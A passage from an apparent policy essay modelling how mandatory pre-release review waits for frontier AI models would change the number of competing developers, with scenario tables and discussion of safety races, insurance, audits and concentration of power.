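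OpenRouter's customers can change models easily, which makes them a poor guide to large companies. A business that has built its software and its staff's habits around one model may find switching expensive even though its contract allows it. New developers can probably enter a market much more easily when its customers can readily switch.

### The entry model with AI figures

In Sutton's entry model, the number of firms in a market is √(S/F), rounded down, where S is what customers spend and F is the sunk cost each firm pays to enter. Suppose customers spend $15 billion a month on frontier models. That is about 2.7 times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If a model sells for six months before a better one replaces it, S is $90 billion. Let F be $4 billion, a little less than Anthropic spent on research computing in half a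 year.

| Case | S | F | √(S/F) | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests, no wait | $90bn | $4.0bn | 4.74 | 4 |
| $0.1 billion of tests, no wait | $90bn | $4.1bn | 4.69 | 4 |
| 30-day wait | $75bn | $4.0bn | 4.33 | 4 |
| 90-day wait | $45bn | $4.0bn | 3.35 | 3 |

The price of the tests hardly affects the number of firms, because it would remove the fourth firm only if F were already between about $5.5 billion and $5.6 billion. Salaries could easily push F above $5.6 billion, and the model would then give three firms without any rule, as many as now compete for the lead. This match is weak evidence for the model, since the inputs are rough and real firms are not equal.

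Market growth may also outweigh the effect of a short wait. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold and its computing costs 3.8-fold. If S and F for the whole market had grown at those rates, there would be room for almost twice as many firms. But a company taking customers from its rivals grows faster than its market, so the true effect is smaller. F may also soon rise faster as commitments to buy computing fall due.

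A model now stays at the frontier for less than six months. Raschka's day counts imply that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later, and Fable 5.2 followed within three months. If each model is sold for 84 days, S falls to $42 billion. With F still at $4 billion, the market supports three firms, or two after a 30-day wait. A developer that releases models more often probably spends less on each. If F shrinks in proportion to the sales period, to about $1.9 billion, the market supports four firms, or three after a 30-day wait. A 90-day wait leaves no time for sales, so the calculation gives no firms in either case.

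That absurd result comes from assuming that a developer earns nothing while it waits. In practice, its older models stay on sale. If every release waits 90 days, each model's replacement is delayed too, so the model still sells for 84 days, starting three months later. An established company that keeps training during the review loses three months of progress once, not three months of sales on every model.

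The loss is smaller still if customers would spend, say, 80% as much on the older model as on the new one. In the six-month example, a 30-day wait then reduces S only to $87 billion and a 90-day wait to $81 billion, and the market supports four firms either way.

An entrant has no older model to sell during validation. As the fourth firm in a market of $15 billion a month, it would earn about $31 million a day towards its sunk costs, so it would need 128 days of sales to recover $4 billion. If its model would sell for six months without a wait, the entrant could wait up to 52 days and still recover that sum. Investors who expect several more models might accept a longer wait, because later models will have an older one earning income while they wait. They would still have to replace about $0.9 billion of income for a 30-day wait and $2.8 billion for a 90-day one.

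The wait therefore has much the same effect as in drugs, where a large company's older medicines pay for its trials, but it lasts months rather than years. It affects very few start-ups, however, because a company has to get close to the frontier before a review affects it, and the costs described above stop most companies before that.

### Who gains from a delay

A review before release usually restricts only what a developer may sell, so the developer can keep using the new model itself. If the model makes a company's research 20% faster, a 90-day review gives the company 18 extra days of progress before any competitor can buy access. An entrant can use its own model in the same way, but it has fewer chips to run the model on and fewer researchers for it to help.

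Companies care a good deal about this advantage. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Outsiders cannot easily tell how large the advantage is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid giving other developers information that could help them move faster. Anthropic has proposed that developers report how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their computing power. If every company did so, a regulator could see whether a developer was gaining from its own wait.

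A wait that covers only the leading developers can also let followers catch up. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach the same score. If Anthropic had held back Fable 5.1 for 30 days and Moonshot had still released Kimi on the same day, the lead would have been 34 days. With a 90-day wait, Kimi would have come out 26 days before Fable 5.1. But the wait might have delayed Kimi too, because followers can learn from the leaders' models once they are on sale.

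Whether followers must also wait depends on the rule. The drug rules cover every company that sells in the United States, so a foreign rival cannot skip the trials. The US government's voluntary AI review reportedly exempts open-weight models, and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that the American bet on frontier models may already be losing ground to cheaper open ones. A long wait with this exemption would probably benefit Chinese open-weight developers and the American companies that rent out computers to run their models. The largest American developers would gain only against new American competitors.

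Long reviews would also strain the agency conducting them. If three developers each release a model every 84 days, they produce about 13 a year. With 30-day reviews, the agency would have about one model under review at any time. With 90-day reviews, it would have about three, and each company would submit a new model before the agency had finished reviewing its last one.

### How the design of a rule changes the number

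Lawmakers can soften the effect of a wait in several ways. The table starts from the worst case above, a 90-day wait in a market where models sell for six months and waiting firms earn nothing. It also assumes that each developer pays $0.1 billion for tests.

| Change to the rule | S | √(S/F) | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $45bn | 3.31 | 3 |
| Government pays for the tests | $45bn | 3.35 | 3 |
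| Published standards shorten the wait by 40% | $63bn | 3.92 | 3 |
| Reviewer must finish in 45 days | $67.5bn | 4.06 | 4 |
| Staged release to customers with 25% of demand | $56bn | 3.70 | 3 |
| Staged release to customers with 50% of demand | $67.5bn | 4.06 | 4 |
| Standards and 25% staged release together | $70bn | 4.12 | 4 |

If newcomers could skip the 90-day wait, the fourth firm would earn at least $5.6 billion over six months and could enter. Exempting newcomers is the simplest way to keep the number of developers up, but it is also the hardest to justify on safety grounds, because a newcomer's model can be as dangerous as anyone else's. An exemption also achieves little when the wait is short, since the fourth firm would enter anyway with a 30-day wait.

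In the example, a 45-day deadline gives the fourth firm enough selling time. It also makes the wait predictable, which helps a start-up even if the average wait stays the same. But an automatic release after a missed deadline would bring back the problem that Khan saw in OpenAI's plan.

Publicly funding the tests barely changes the number of firms. The money helps entrants far more if the agency spends it on staff to shorten review. Ten fewer days of review are worth about $310 million to the fourth firm, three times the assumed price of the tests. Public funding of the tests does give evaluators less reason to please the developer, because their income doesn't depend on it.

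Under staged release, a developer could sell to a limited group of customers while the review continues, as the US executive order allows with trusted partners. In the example, these early customers would have to account for about 46% of demand for the market to support a fourth firm. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a handful of partners would not be enough. An entrant may not have any large customers. If officials help choose the partners, they also influence which developers get early income.

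The table's 40% for published standards is Ariel Stern's estimate of how much faster the FDA approved medical devices after it issued guidance. The estimate rests on few cases and only illustrates what published AI standards might do. Such standards would cost little and help newcomers most, since established developers already know the reviewers.

The table applies best to a start-up and overstates all these effects for companies already selling older models. The number of firms also depends on the size of the market. If customers spent $30 billion a month, the 90-day wait would leave room for four firms without any of these changes.

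A government could also intervene before training instead of making developers wait before release. Belfield suggests that regulators might eventually approve large training runs before they start and let only companies that accept oversight acquire the chips for them. A wait at that stage costs an entrant less because it has not yet spent the money to train the model, whereas holding back a finished $4 billion model for 90 days costs about $200 million in forgone returns at 20% a year. But the reviewer would have to judge a model that did not yet exist, and a company denied chips could not enter at all.

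Lawmakers might instead regulate only the companies that adapt general models for uses such as medicine or law. This would spare new frontier developers the wait, but it could make the products less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general system and a specialist that adapts it. If only the specialist must meet a weak standard, the developer can do less safety work because the specialist will have to make up part of the difference. Total safety is then lower than with no rule. In the model, this happens only when the standard is no stricter than the level the two would have reached anyway. Suitable standards for both can raise safety and both companies' profits, because each can rely on the other to do its share. The model has only one general developer, so it does not show how such standards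 would affect competition between general developers.

Some rules could both improve safety and help entrants. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that meets every visible requirement, such as documentation and standard tests, while doing too little to prevent harm. The vendor can do this partly because customers who cannot easily leave have little reason to monitor it. In a worked example, the chance of harm is 37% when switching is hard and nobody has independent audit rights. Easier switching cuts it to 27%, and adding strong audit rights brings it to zero. The inputs are illustrative, so only the direction of the changes means much. Easier switching would also help a new developer win its first customers, and an audit does not have to delay a release.

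Compulsory insurance is another way to avoid a fixed wait. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes that the major developers buy cover for catastrophes from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). The insurer would inspect the developers and could charge riskier ones more. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although the company did not fund the research. The problem for competition is that an entrant would have to buy its cover from a body owned by its established rivals, which could charge a high price or take a long time to decide. Requiring the mutual to accept any developer on published terms would reduce that danger.

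### Whether fewer developers would be safer

If a wait did reduce the number of developers, some people would count that as a benefit. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, makes the best-known argument for this view. In its model, several teams race to build a powerful AI, and the first to succeed wins everything. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

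The outcome depends on how much the teams want to beat each other. Let h be their hostility. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, and at 1 it thinks a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Let n be the number of teams, and suppose their capabilities vary at random between 0 and μ. If no team knows how capable it or the others are, each one chooses

safety level = μ / (n × h)

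up to a maximum of 1. With μ and h both at 1, four teams choose a safety level of 0.25 and three choose 0.33, so losing one team lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, which is a reason for some caution about publishing measurements of who is ahead.

The number of teams and their hostility have equal weight in the formula. If the four teams' hostility fell to 0.25, all of them would choose full safety. An agreement that made each company less afraid of losing to the others could therefore improve safety more than removing one company would. Pachocki suggested common limits, which would be such an agreement, and Kaplan offered to work on shared measures. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

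A rule in one country also removes few developers from the race. If all 22 developers that Gul names were in the race, a US rule that drove out one would raise the safety level only from 0.045 to 0.048. If only the three leaders were in the race, driving one out would raise it from 0.33 to 0.5, but the closest followers are only months behind and might take its place.

The model leaves out the fact that nobody has won the race for good and developers sell one AI model after another, so an accident now would hurt their later sales. It also counts only the winner's mistakes, although criminals could misuse a weaker AI model from the company in tenth place. Most important here, it assumes that teams choose their own safety levels. If a regulator could hold every team to at least 0.6, the winner's safety level would be at least 0.6 whether three teams competed or thirty.

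Trout gives an economic reason why developers might invest more in safety if there were fewer of them. Much safety research has a high fixed cost, and competitors benefit from it without paying. A company with half the market would keep more of the benefit of its own research than one with a twentieth. A serious accident at one company would also damage the reputation of all the others, and each company has less control over that risk when there are many. Governments can deal with these problems without reducing the number of companies, for example by paying for safety research.

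A market with few developers has its own dangers, because fewer people would decide how the most capable systems behave and who may use them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, because the group would no longer need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. This danger grows if only a few people control the strongest systems. Control within a company can also be concentrated. According to Nolan, Anthropic's seven co-founders hold most of the power in the company through special shares. Mowshowitz writes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust that the company set up to help govern it.

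Fewer companies would be easier for a government to supervise, which is part of Belfield's case for regulating through computing power, but also easier for it to control for its own ends. And if most businesses relied on one or two models, a single hidden fault could affect nearly all of them at once, like the Waymo cars that stopped together in San Francisco's power cut. By contrast, Gul argues that so many companies in China build capable models that the failure of one or two would hardly matter.

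Having fewer developers does not necessarily make them race less. Quirke and colleagues argue that the leading companies have reason to test too little and report too few risks, because each expects the winner to take most of the market. If a wait left two such companies instead of three, each would have more to gain from overtaking the other. The safety argument for a wait therefore has to depend on the faults that reviewers find and developers fix during it, not on a reduction in the number of competitors.
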